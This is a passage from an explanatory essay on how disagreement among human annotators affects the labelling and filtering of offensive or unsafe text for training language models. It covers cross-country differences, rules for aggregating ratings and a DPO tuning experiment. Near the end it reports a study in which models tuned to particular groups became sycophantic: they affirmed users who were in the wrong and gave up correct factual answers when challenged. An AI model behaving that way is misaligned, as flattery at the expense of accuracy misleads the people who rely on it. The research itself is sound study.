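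Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked people to predict what members of another group would find offensive. Republicans and independents largely agreed about which abortion comments would offend Democrats (kappa 0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' own answers no better than chance. A panel without Democrats could therefore agree on what offends Democrats and still be wrong, so asking reviewers to guess for absent groups is a poor substitute for including them.

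People can also overestimate these divisions. Solomon and colleagues (2024), listed in the references of Chen and Lee's *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), found that American partisans agree about which hate speech to censor but don't realise it. This is compatible with the abortion results, because people can agree on overt hate and still disagree about an argument over policy.

Two smaller findings suggest that the effect of politics depends on the task. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), annotators labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news, and their political leaning affected disagreement more than their sexual orientation did. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), party affected how annotators classified the subject of a comment, but not whether they thought it expressed regret or came from a vaccinated person. Even when classifying the subject, Republicans and Democrats agreed with each other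 about as well as annotators did overall.

Other studies have found that politics has little effect on toxicity ratings. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Political affiliation had only a small effect on their ratings, while religion, LGBTQ+ status and being a parent had larger ones. A 2025 fine-tuning experiment found no significant effect of politics. These results are compatible with those of Sap and colleagues. Conservatives may rate some kinds of text higher and others lower, which would bring the average difference close to zero. Politics may also matter less for ordinary comments than for posts chosen to test racial attitudes.

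Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for interactions of this sort. They reanalysed four datasets, accounting for annotators who generally give higher ratings and texts that generally receive them. In the two datasets they analysed whole, no annotator trait had a reliable effect by itself. But in one of them, the effect of ideology depended on age. Older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Comparing all conservatives with all liberals would obscure this difference. Their method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may also have hidden modest effects of politics.

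The number of ratings limits what anyone can conclude about a particular post. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) reanalysed four datasets, including the one Sap and colleagues released, which has five or six ratings per post. On some posts, opinion stayed divided however they grouped the annotators. They estimate that up to 20 annotators per post are enough to attribute such splits reliably. Few instruction-data projects could collect that many ratings for every pair, but a project could collect extra ratings for the pairs on which its first reviewers disagree.

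A pool of reviewers can also be unbalanced in other ways, such as by gender. Chen and Lee used judgements from 16,221 Americans to simulate teams of 20 moderators, with one person deciding on each comment. Moderation removed 22.5% of the toxicity women perceived when 10% of the team were men, but 12% when 90% were men. OpenAssistant's mostly male reviewers may have had a similar effect.

In these simulations, Black users still saw the least reduction when annotators matched the population, because a minority's judgements rarely decide the outcome even when it is proportionally represented. Maurer and colleagues suggest choosing annotators to suit the item, for instance by asking many women from different backgrounds to rate texts with slurs against women. An instruction data project could do the same for pairs about race or abortion, and use any available annotators for pairs about recipes.

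## Offence across countries: the D3CODE study and how much background explains

The studies of political beliefs relied mostly on American annotators, but projects like Aya have contributors and users around the world. In the 2023 experiment that tested the effect of a definition, Davani and colleagues also measured how offence varies between countries. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions: Arab culture, the Indian cultural sphere, Latin America, North America, Oceania, the Sinosphere (China and its neighbours), Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe.

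*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset, released in April 2024, of offensiveness ratings for more than 4,500 sentences. Annotators, balanced by gender and age, rated online comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive" and answered a questionnaire about their moral values. People from different regions rated the same sentences, so a region's ratings cannot be stricter merely because its annotators saw ruder comments.

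The comments were in English, so participants in Brazil or Japan had to read English well. They may have had more contact with American or British ideas of offence than other people in their countries, so the true differences between countries could be larger than the measured ones.

### Significant differences between regions

The eight regions form 28 pairs, and average ratings differed significantly in 25 of them. If the regions had all been alike, only one or two pairs would have differed significantly at the usual 5% threshold, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

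A statistically significant difference can still be small. If the participants were split evenly, each region would have about 540 people, and two regional averages would have to differ by only about a tenth of a standard deviation to be significant. Davani and colleagues also estimated that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%.

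Together these add up to 43.1%, of which country and region contribute about a twelfth. If the figures describe how strict people are in general, the typical gap between two people from different regions is only about 4% wider than between two people from the same country. Some of the individual variance may come from how people use the scale, since one person may give a 4 for the same level of offence that another rates a 3.

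The definition narrowed the gaps between regions, so those gaps probably came partly from differences in how people understood "offensive". But the definition covered only the top of the scale, so participants still had to decide for themselves what separated a 2 from a 3.

### Moral values

The questionnaire measured six moral concerns:

- care, which is concern about suffering
- equality, or treating people alike
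- proportionality, or rewarding people according to what they contribute
- loyalty to one's group
- respect for authority
- purity, which covers bodily and spiritual cleanliness and disgust at its violation.

Participants in different regions placed different value on care and purity, which helped to explain the regional differences in offence. People who valued either more tended to find the comments more offensive.

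Statisticians call this mediation. Suppose one region rates comments 0.3 points higher than another on average. If the gap shrinks to 0.2 points when the researchers compare only people with equal purity scores, purity accounts for a third of the original gap. The remaining 0.2 points must come from something else, such as other beliefs or a different understanding of the question.

Concerns about care and purity can lead to different objections. A completion that mocks a disabled person offends against care. A crude joke about a religious rite offends against purity, and someone who cares little about purity may see no problem with it. If a project's reviewers all care about suffering but not about purity, they would probably reject the mockery and accept the joke.

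This evidence may be flawed because some people choose high numbers on any scale, so they would appear to have both strong moral concerns and a strong sense of offence. But that habit would affect all six concerns, so it does not easily explain why care and purity stood out. It is harder to tell whether moral concerns influence offence or the reverse, because the researchers observed people's values and did not change them.

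### Global and local harms

D3CODE records how people in different countries react to existing text. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) describe how Cohere, whose research arm ran Aya, instead paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that could lead a model to produce something harmful. Each writer also marked the harm as global, meaning people everywhere would recognise it, or local, meaning a reader needs to know the culture or its history to understand it.

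| Language | Prompts | Global | Local | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 987 | 569 | 418 | 42% |
| French | 813 | 450 | 363 | 45% |
| Spanish | 782 | 510 | 272 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 608 | 307 | 34% |
| Arabic | 900 | 730 | 170 | 19% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 747 | 260 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 764 | 242 | 24% |
| Filipino | 1,009 | 512 | 497 | 49% |
| Total | 7,419 | 4,890 | 2,529 | 34% |

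The instructions for writers include a mild example of a local harm, in which a mother asks how to make sure her "little monkey" grows up healthy. "Little monkey" is an affectionate name for a baby in some languages, but it is very offensive in Persian. Even a careful English-speaking reviewer would have no reason to flag it.

Another example in the instructions is a question about the best way to consume marijuana, which counts as local because many countries allow the drug. Reviewers would understand this question but disagree about it because their laws differ. A Filipino prompt about why the Badjao should not be educated was marked as local. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out, and most outsiders would object to the question once they knew that.

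So the local label covers several kinds of disagreement. An explanatory note would help an outsider understand "little monkey" or the reference to the Badjao, but would not settle whether a dataset should include advice on marijuana. The label can also be hard to apply. Aakanksha and colleagues list a request about seppuku, a Japanese form of ritual suicide, as a local case, although suicide is a concern everywhere. They warn in their instructions that many earlier submissions had the wrong answer to the global-or-local question.

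That is understandable, because writers had to guess how people in other countries would react, and such guesses failed even within one country in Weerasooriya and colleagues' study. The differences in the table may therefore partly reflect how writers in each language understood the question, so they don't show that Filipino has more local harms than Arabic.

Aakanksha and colleagues also tested whether training on global harms helps with local harms, and the reverse. They took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language, had a model write many variations, and collected two answers to each. GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair, and the team trained a smaller model in six of the eight languages to prefer those answers. About 15% of the training examples concerned safety. The table gives the share of the model's answers that GPT-4 then judged harmful.

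| Safety prompts used in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local prompts alone worked best for both local and global harms. This is encouraging for a project that can't collect examples of every local harm, since the model evidently learned something more general than a list of forbidden words. It is unclear why local prompts worked better than global ones, and Aakanksha and colleagues call for more research.

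GPT-4 may also have been too lenient a judge. Native speakers who checked a sample of the original model's answers rated 56.7% of them harmful, compared with GPT-4's 30.8%. For the model trained on both kinds of harm, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. By the native speakers' count, training still roughly halved the share of harmful answers, but GPT-4 flagged only about half as many as they did. GPT-4 and the native speakers agreed on 79.7% of the trained model's answers, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of about 0.44).

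French was an exception to the overall averages, as the trained model gave fewer harmful answers in total but more in response to local prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that automatic judges may be poorly suited to culturally sensitive examples, so it is hard to know whether the model got worse on those prompts.

### Disagreement within a country

Reviewers from the same country may disagree. For *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar asked three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India to judge 1,095 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. A reply counted as unsafe if it was toxic, agreed with a toxic prompt, or gave advice that should come from a professional such as a doctor.

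The Indian raters agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. The Nigerian raters' kappa was 0.19, lower than the 0.32 for all six raters together. If the correction for chance was similar in each group, kappa for a Nigerian and an Indian rater would be roughly 0.33, compared with an average of about 0.31 for two raters from the same country. In this small group, sharing a country did not make raters more likely to agree.

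The six raters did differ sharply from the dataset's original labels, which Ajayi and colleagues treat as reflecting Western views. The share of exchanges labelled unsafe rose from 46% in the original labels to 88% in the new ones, and from 44% to almost 99% in the "biased opinion" category. The raters often objected because the chatbot had not challenged a hateful remark, even if its own reply was polite. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures prefer confronting bad behaviour to responding tactfully.

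Culture is only one possible explanation. Classifiers had produced the original labels in two of the five categories, and the new label was "unsafe" if just three of the six raters chose it. The raters also had to write a reason for each label, which may have made them look harder for problems. Four of the six were living outside their country of birth, and three people are too few to represent Nigeria or India.

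A larger comparison, CREHate (2024), collected hate speech labels from annotators in Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the US. Ajayi and colleagues report that all five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts, and that any two countries differed on about 26%. Separating out the effect of country would also require knowing how often two panels from the same country differ. Annotators disagreed about what counted as sarcasm and had their own biases on divisive topics, and both can happen within one country.

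### A rating in three parts

How much can a reviewer's background tell a project about that reviewer's ratings? Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, answer this by dividing each rating into three parts:

*y* = *c*(*x*) + *δ*(*x*, *z*) + *ε*

Here *y* is 1 if the annotator calls text *x* offensive and 0 otherwise. The baseline *c*(*x*) is the share of a broad group of people who would call the text offensive. The shift *δ*(*x*, *z*) is how far people with background *z* depart from that baseline on this text. The remainder *ε* is what background does not explain, and it averages zero among people with the same background.

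For example, suppose 40% of all annotators would object to a joke, but 55% of those over 50 would. The baseline is 0.40 and the shift for annotators over 50 is +0.15. If an annotator over 50 objects, the rating is 1 and the remainder is 1 − 0.55, or +0.45. If one doesn't, the rating is 0 and the remainder is −0.55. Either way, the remainder is at least three times the size of the shift.

The variation in ratings that background doesn't explain reflects lasting personal views, but also tiredness, inattention and close calls that an annotator could have rated either way. One rating of each item per person cannot separate these causes, but showing annotators some items twice could.

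Wang and colleagues estimated the size of the shift in three datasets: D3CODE, POPQUORN, and DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. They calculated how much annotators' ratings of the same text varied and how much of that variation each demographic trait explained by itself. The traits included age and gender in all three datasets, race and education in DICES and POPQUORN, and country, region and socioeconomic status in D3CODE.

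No trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Pairs of annotators who rated the same text agreed 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. Pairs from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

These estimates each cover a single trait. Combinations of traits may explain more, as Maurer and colleagues found for ideology and age, but Wang and colleagues had too few annotators in each combination to estimate this reliably. Their test data also included only 77 texts from D3CODE, although an average of 32.6 people had rated each.

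### Two groups that really differ

Davani and colleagues found regional differences that were almost certainly real, while Wang and colleagues found that background explains very little. To see how both can be true, suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that 30% of A and 45% of B object to a text. Group B is 50% more likely to object, which most people would call a substantial difference.

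Overall, 37.5% of people object. For a yes-or-no rating, the variance is the share who object times the share who do not, which is 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. Each group is 7.5 points from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.075², or 0.0056. Dividing this by 0.234 gives 0.024, so group membership explains about 2.4% of the variance.

The effect on agreement is just as small. Two people from group A agree if both object or neither does, and the probability of that is 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%. Two people from group B agree 50.5% of the time, so the average for same-group pairs is 54.25%. Two people from different groups agree with probability 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 52%. Same-group pairs therefore agree only about 2 percentage points more often.

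For two equal groups, the difference in agreement is always the square of the gap between them. Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so even a sizeable gap has little effect:

| Share of A who object | Share of B who object | Variation explained by group | Extra agreement in same-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 40% | 0.3% | 0.25 points |
| 30% | 45% | 2.4% | 2.25 points |
| 25% | 50% | 6.7% | 6.25 points |
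| 12.5% | 62.5% | 26.7% | 25 points |

The figures Wang and colleagues report are therefore compatible with differences between groups that many people would care about. With two equal groups, 3.1 points of extra agreement corresponds to a gap of nearly 18 points in how often the two groups object. This is only a rough guide, because the real datasets have more than two groups, and their sizes are unequal.

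Now suppose a project wants to predict whether one reviewer will object. Without knowing the reviewer's group, the best guess is that they will not, which is right 62.5% of the time. Fewer than half of the reviewers in group A and in group B object, so the best guess is the same for both groups, and knowing the group doesn't make it more accurate.

If one person from each group reads the text, there is a 31.5% chance that only the person from group B objects and a 16.5% chance that only the person from group A does. In the remaining 52% of cases, they agree. A project that compared the groups using only these two people would often find no difference, or one in the wrong direction.

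The difference between the groups becomes visible when many people rate the text. With 100 people from each group, the 15-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, and with 500 it is about five times. Averaging leaves the gap unchanged but divides the variance from individual differences by the number of people.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they used language models to predict annotators' ratings of a text, with or without the annotator's demographic profile. The profile barely helped the models predict individual ratings, even when they had to reason about it. Accuracy was 58.7% without the profile and 58.8% with it, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text, the correlation with the share of annotators who objected rose from 0.434 without profiles to 0.543 with them.

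Only part of this improvement came from knowledge about particular groups. The models also estimated how many people overall would object to each text, and without a profile they overestimated agreement. They predicted that 37.1% of the texts would each draw objections from fewer than 10% of people, when the true figure was 16.8%. With profiles and reasoning, the predicted share fell to 25.6%. Mentioning a background seems to have made the models predict more disagreement in general.

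In one example from D3CODE, a Japanese annotator objected to a text that most annotators thought inoffensive. Annotators in Japan were generally less likely than others to call texts offensive, so a rule based on the country's average would have predicted no objection. A trained model correctly predicted the objection because the text concerned a subject with a sensitive history in Japan. Such successes were uncommon. In tests for effects specific to a group and a text, the best models scored less than 4 points above chance. The models also sometimes relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

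### Recruiting reviewers by quota

A project might respond to these differences by setting demographic quotas, such as one reviewer from each of several regions for every pair. This will not capture each region's view of each pair, because a single reviewer from Latin America mostly contributes their own opinion, and another Latin American reviewer might well say the opposite.

Learning how a group sees one text would take far more people. If about 45% of the group would object, a project needs ratings from around 95 members to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Even D3CODE has only about four ratings per region for a typical text, which gives a margin of error of nearly 50 points. Its regional averages are reliable because they combine ratings of thousands of texts.

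Quotas do affect a dataset as a whole. If 10,000 pairs like the one in the example each had one reviewer, a team drawn only from group A would reject about 3,000 of them, a team drawn only from group B about 4,500, and an even mixture about 3,750. Small differences between people add up over many decisions, which is why the proportion of men mattered in the moderation teams that Chen and Lee simulated. A quota is a reasonable way to stop one group's average strictness from determining what a dataset contains.

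A project whose main aim is to catch more objectionable pairs may do better by adding reviewers of any background. Suppose it sends a pair to an editor whenever at least one reviewer objects. The middle column below uses the same two groups. The last column uses an English pair containing "little monkey", with Persian speakers as group B and invented objection rates of 2% in group A and 90% in group B.

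| Reviewers | 30% of A and 45% of B object | 2% of A and 90% of B object |
|---|---|---|
| Three from A | 66% | 6% |
| Four from A | 76% | 8% |
| Two from A, one from B | 73% | 90% |

For the ordinary text, adding a fourth reviewer from group A helps slightly more than replacing one of the three with someone from group B. For "little monkey", adding reviewers from group A barely helps, and nearly all the improvement comes from including one Persian speaker. Group membership would explain about 78% of the variation on this text.

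Such cases can matter a lot but barely affect the averages that Wang and colleagues report. If 5% of the texts in a dataset were like "little monkey" and the groups did not differ on the rest, group membership would explain only about 4% of the variation overall, so the low averages are a poor reason to do without local reviewers.

Maurer and colleagues suggest matching reviewers to items. Here, that would mean giving a pair about the Badjao to someone who knows the Philippines. A local label also lets a project change or drop a pair in one language and keep it in the others. Someone first has to notice that a pair needs local knowledge, so a few reviewers from each place where people will use the model should read a sample of all the pairs.

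Projects can also measure each reviewer's strictness, instead of inferring it from their background, by asking every new reviewer to rate the same ten texts. If the variance figures from Davani and colleagues apply here, a reviewer's average rating would account for almost 90% of the variation in general strictness, while country and region account for about 8%. A project could then assign both strict and lenient reviewers to each pair. In the Aya languages with only one annotator, that person's strictness alone determines what gets through.

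## Combining disagreeing ratings: DICES and a 2025 fine-tuning experiment

When reviewers have read a pair carefully and still disagree, the project needs an aggregation rule to turn their votes into a decision about whether to keep it. This rule can matter as much as the choice of reviewers. Most annotation tasks collect only three to five ratings per item, too few to show how a wider group would have voted.

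In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a varied group of at least 60 people rate the safety of each chatbot conversation. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety.

### The DICES conversations

The conversations come from a collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer within five turns. One sample has 990 conversations, and 173 people in the US and India each rated part of it. The other has 350, and 123 Americans rated all of them. The team discarded the ratings of 19 of these Americans for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 usable ratings per conversation.

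Many of the attempts to provoke the chatbot had little effect. In-house experts considered more than 40% of the 350 conversations benign and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, includes a mild example from the larger sample, in which a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies that the user doesn't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Most people would probably call this reply safe, though someone might find it cold.

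Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and policy violations such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe", so the label is much broader than "offensive". *GRASP* (2023), which reanalyses the data, applies the same rule, under which a conversation "need only be unsafe for one reason".

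Each rater's verdict already combines 16 answers, because a single "yes" makes it "unsafe". If a rater had an independent 2% chance of answering "yes" to each question, about 28% of their verdicts would be "unsafe" (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Real answers are probably not independent, which makes the effect smaller, but a longer list of questions still produces stricter verdicts from the same people.

### How 104 votes spread

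Of the 36,400 verdicts on the smaller sample, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". If raters split in the same proportions on a single conversation, about 63 would vote safe, 34 unsafe and 7 unsure, so a majority vote would pass the conversation even though 34 people had rated it unsafe.

An ordinary project would have asked only a few of those people, and the conversation could easily have ended up with either label. If the project picked three of the 104 at random, at least two would say "unsafe" about 25% of the time, and at least one would say so about 70% of the time.

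The 350 conversations vary around this average. If they had all split in exactly these proportions, two raters would agree on whether a conversation was unsafe about 56% of the time. Wang and colleagues found agreement of 63% to 71% in the three datasets they studied, including DICES. Agreement in that range would mean that the share of "unsafe" votes has a standard deviation of roughly 19 to 28 percentage points across conversations. Some conversations would be close to unanimous, but shares anywhere from 10% to 60% would be common.

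Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such a lopsided gap, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out across 104 votes per conversation. The experts, who also write the guidelines for raters, probably applied a stricter standard than most of the crowd. Flagging a conversation even when fewer than half of the raters call it unsafe would resolve some of these disagreements, but it would also flag some conversations that the experts considered safe.

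### Panels of three and ten

The effect of a rule is easy to calculate if a project picks its reviewers at random and they vote independently. Let *p* be the share of all potential reviewers who would object to an item. A majority of three objects with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

where the first term covers exactly two objections and the second covers three. If 20% of people object, this is 0.096 + 0.008, or about 10%. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers objects is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 49% for three reviewers and 89% for ten.

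The table gives the chance that each rule flags an item, depending on how many people would object to it.

| Rule for flagging | 2% object | 20% object | 50% object | 80% object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of three | under 0.01% | 0.8% | 13% | 51% |
| Majority of three | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 6% | 49% | 88% | 99% |
| At least two of ten | 1.6% | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Any one of ten | 18% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

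The choice of rule for combining ratings matters little for overt abuse. If 95% of people would object to an item, a majority of three reviewers flags it 99% of the time. If 20% would object, the chance that it is flagged ranges from less than 1% to 89% depending on the rule, even when the reviewers are equally careful.

Letting any one of ten reviewers reject an item catches most contested text, but it also flags 18% of items that only 2% of people object to. These flagged items can outnumber the contested ones. In a dataset with 1,000 pairs that 20% of people object to and 99,000 that 2% object to, the rule flags about 890 of the contested pairs and 18,100 of the others. Requiring a majority of three reviewers flags only about 100 of the contested pairs and 120 of the others.

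Requiring two objections out of ten is a reasonable compromise because it flags about 620 contested pairs and 1,600 others, but it takes a million readings, compared with 300,000 for panels of three. The project can use fewer readings by starting with three reviewers and adding seven more only if at least one of the three objects. If it still requires two objections in total, this method flags about 410 contested pairs and 870 others with around 344,000 readings. It catches four times as many contested pairs as a simple majority of three, with about 15% more readings.

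In all of these figures, a mistaken vote counts the same as a sincere one. If nobody objects to a recipe but each reviewer has a 2% chance of clicking the wrong button, at least one of ten reviewers will flag it 18% of the time. A second look at flagged items would correct most of these errors.

### Who loses under each rule

Adding reviewers can make a majority rule less sensitive to a minority's objections. If 20% of people object to an item, one reviewer chosen at random flags it 20% of the time. A majority of a three-person panel flags it about 10% of the time, and a majority of an eleven-person panel only about 1%. This is because a larger panel's majority is more likely to match the majority view, which is that the item is acceptable.

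This matters most when the same people are repeatedly outvoted. Suppose a fifth of the reviewers belong to a religious minority, and all of them object to a certain kind of joke that nobody else minds. Of 1,000 such jokes, panels of three that decide by majority will keep about 900, even though no reviewer has made a mistake. Proportional representation doesn't prevent this, as Chen and Lee showed for Black users by simulating moderation teams.

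The objecting 20% can also be different people for each item. Annotators object to different things, so everyone is outvoted occasionally. This is probably the more common case, as no single demographic trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES ratings. The vote count is the same in both cases, so a project can only tell them apart if it records who objected to what.

Removing an item when any one reviewer rejects it protects the religious minority much better. Panels of ten would let through only about 107 of the 1,000 jokes. But this rule gives the same veto to the stranger in Simester and von Hirsch's example who objects to orange ties. A reviewer who rejects 15% of the items they read would get all of those items removed, whatever the other nine thought. OpenAssistant limited this problem by deciding spam by majority vote and sending harm tags to a moderator, who could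 overrule an eccentric objection.

Asking annotators a narrower question also reduces the problem. Detailed guidelines brought them close to unanimity in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, and when annotators nearly agree, most rules for combining their ratings give the same result.

### Training on all ratings, averages or consensus

A project that collects several ratings can keep the disagreement among them instead of reducing them to one vote. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping it changes the resulting models.

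For the 2025 experiment, researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five answers from a language model without safety training. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile. One asks why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the answer accepts the premise and blames their upbringing. To get varied answers, the researchers told the model to respond as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants used a five-point scale to show how much they agreed that each answer was toxic. They also rated each answer on four other qualities, including helpfulness.

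The 1,761 prompt and answer pairs had about three raters each, and the raters disagreed on about 85% of them. That figure overstates the conflict, because any difference counted, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people each choosing at random between two neighbouring points would differ 75% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a more informative measure, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each gender, political and ethnic group that the team compared, so members of the same group disagreed substantially.

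Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so if half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. Political orientation had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, though conservatives rated answers as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did.

The result for politics doesn't rule out a difference as large as the one for gender. The published estimate and its p-value imply a 95% interval from about 21% lower odds for conservatives to 12% higher. Only 19% of participants were conservative or leaned that way. The prompts were about gender, and prompts about abortion or immigration might have divided people differently.

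The team then fine-tuned seven small and medium-sized models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. For a prompt with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻))

where *s*(*y*) is the log-probability that the model now gives an answer minus the log-probability it gave before training, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Before training, both *s* values are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's *s* two units above the other's, the loss falls to 0.13. Participants' ratings determined which answer was preferred, so combining them differently gave the models different lessons.

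The last column shows the change in toxicity compared with the untuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The label counts are estimates based on the dataset's size and overall rate of disagreement.

| How the team combined ratings | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
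| One rater's label | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information, and that majority votes and consensus weaken training by suppressing minority views. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as full consensus did. On a test of general knowledge, the models trained on every rating scored between 1.8 points lower and 2.5 points higher than before, so the training did not consistently lower their scores.

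### Other explanations for the result

The poor result for consensus may only reflect a lack of data. Participants agreed completely on about 15% of the pairs, so the consensus models had about a twentieth as many labels as the models trained on every rating. Ali and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that consensus "results in fewer examples". They equalised the amount of data when they compared demographic groups but describe no such step for this experiment. A fair test would train further models on 260 pairs chosen at random. If toxicity again fell by only about 0.04, the consensus rule would not be the cause of the poor result.

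Data size could also explain why keeping every rating worked better than using one rater's label, because keeping every rating gave three times as many labels. Data size is less likely to explain the gap between averages and majority votes, which both gave one label per pair, so that comparison is the most convincing evidence that the rule for combining ratings itself mattered.

The 2025 experiment is weaker evidence that minority views made the models safer, because averaging, which also erases disagreement, reduced toxicity about as much as keeping every rating. An answer rated 1, 3 and 5 gets the same average as one that everybody rated 3.

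The design also put majority voting at a disadvantage. With five options and about three raters, there is often no majority. If the ratings are 2, 4 and 5, each has one vote, and the team broke such ties at random. Averaging them gives 3.67, which rounds to 4 and reflects all three ratings. This would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater's label. Three reviewers who vote to keep or drop an item always produce a majority, so the result applies less to that kind of vote.

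The team also reduced the five-point ratings to fewer options. Toxicity fell by 0.225 with three options and by 0.198 with two. The two-option version again had less data because it left out neutral ratings, but a yes-or-no question also discards information about how strongly people feel.

Another weakness is that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the tuned models' answers. Two experts checked only 50 of its scores and agreed with about 85% of them, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 95%. A more basic problem is that GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of toxicity to every answer, even though the experiment was meant to preserve differences between people. It would be useful to know whether women and men, or liberals and conservatives, also found the models trained on all ratings less toxic.

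### From rating answers to filtering pairs

Ali and colleagues studied ratings of a model's answers, so applying their results to the filtering of human-written pairs is an inference. DPO uses a toxic answer as an example of what to avoid, whereas a filter removes it, so the model learns nothing from it. The answers in the experiment were also far more provocative than ordinary instruction data, where reviewers would agree about most items.

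The most plausible lesson for filtering is to collect more than yes-or-no judgments. A project could ask reviewers to rate how objectionable each pair is on a five-point scale, then remove pairs whose average rating is above a cut-off. Severe objections would then count for more than mild ones, whereas a yes-or-no vote counts them equally.

A project could also keep contested pairs but give them less weight in training. If one of five reviewers objected to a pair, that pair would count four-fifths as much as an undisputed one. This preserves disagreement that a filter would discard, but it would handle overt abuse poorly, because a threat that four of five reviewers rejected would still have a fifth of its normal weight. The project would therefore also have to choose a cut-off for removing pairs entirely.

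Releasing the individual votes lets whoever uses the data choose how to combine them. A developer of an assistant for children could drop every pair that anyone objected to, while a developer of a tool for content moderators might drop only those that a majority rejected. The project would also have to release the pairs it rejected, clearly labelled, because otherwise developers could make its rule stricter but not looser.

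### Tuning a model to one group

Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings instead of combining everyone's. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035. The gap between keeping every rating and majority voting was more than twice as large, at 0.084, so in this experiment the rule for combining ratings made more difference than the raters' gender. Training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on how emotionally aware the models were.

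Later work looked for side effects more widely and found some. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tuned four models to each of 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They trained the models to argue for each group's most common survey answers, then measured sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

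The same amount of training improved the models' agreement with some groups more than others. With DPO, the share of questions on which the models matched Democrats' most common answer rose from about 40% to 53%, while the share for Republicans rose only from about 35% to 42%. Agreement with women also improved more than agreement with men.

The models also changed on tasks unrelated to the survey. The team gave them posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Models tuned to Republicans became less affirming towards these writers in all four cases, while models tuned to Democrats became more affirming in three of the four.

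In one post, the writer had left work for hours because a grandmother was in hospital, and a supervisor complained about the absence. The Democrat-tuned model's reply was reassuring and suggested that the employer had staffing problems. The reply from the Republican-tuned model pointed to workplace policies on time off. The closest training example was a survey question about cutting working hours for family reasons, which the two groups had answered in opposite ways.

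This difference may reflect values more than flattery. Zhao and colleagues note that a model that has learned a group's view of family obligations may judge such a post differently without being more sycophantic. But the Democrat-tuned models also gave up fewer correct factual answers when a user challenged them, which is harder to explain by a difference in values. Different kinds of sycophancy often moved in opposite directions, so averaging all the scores hid at least half of the change.

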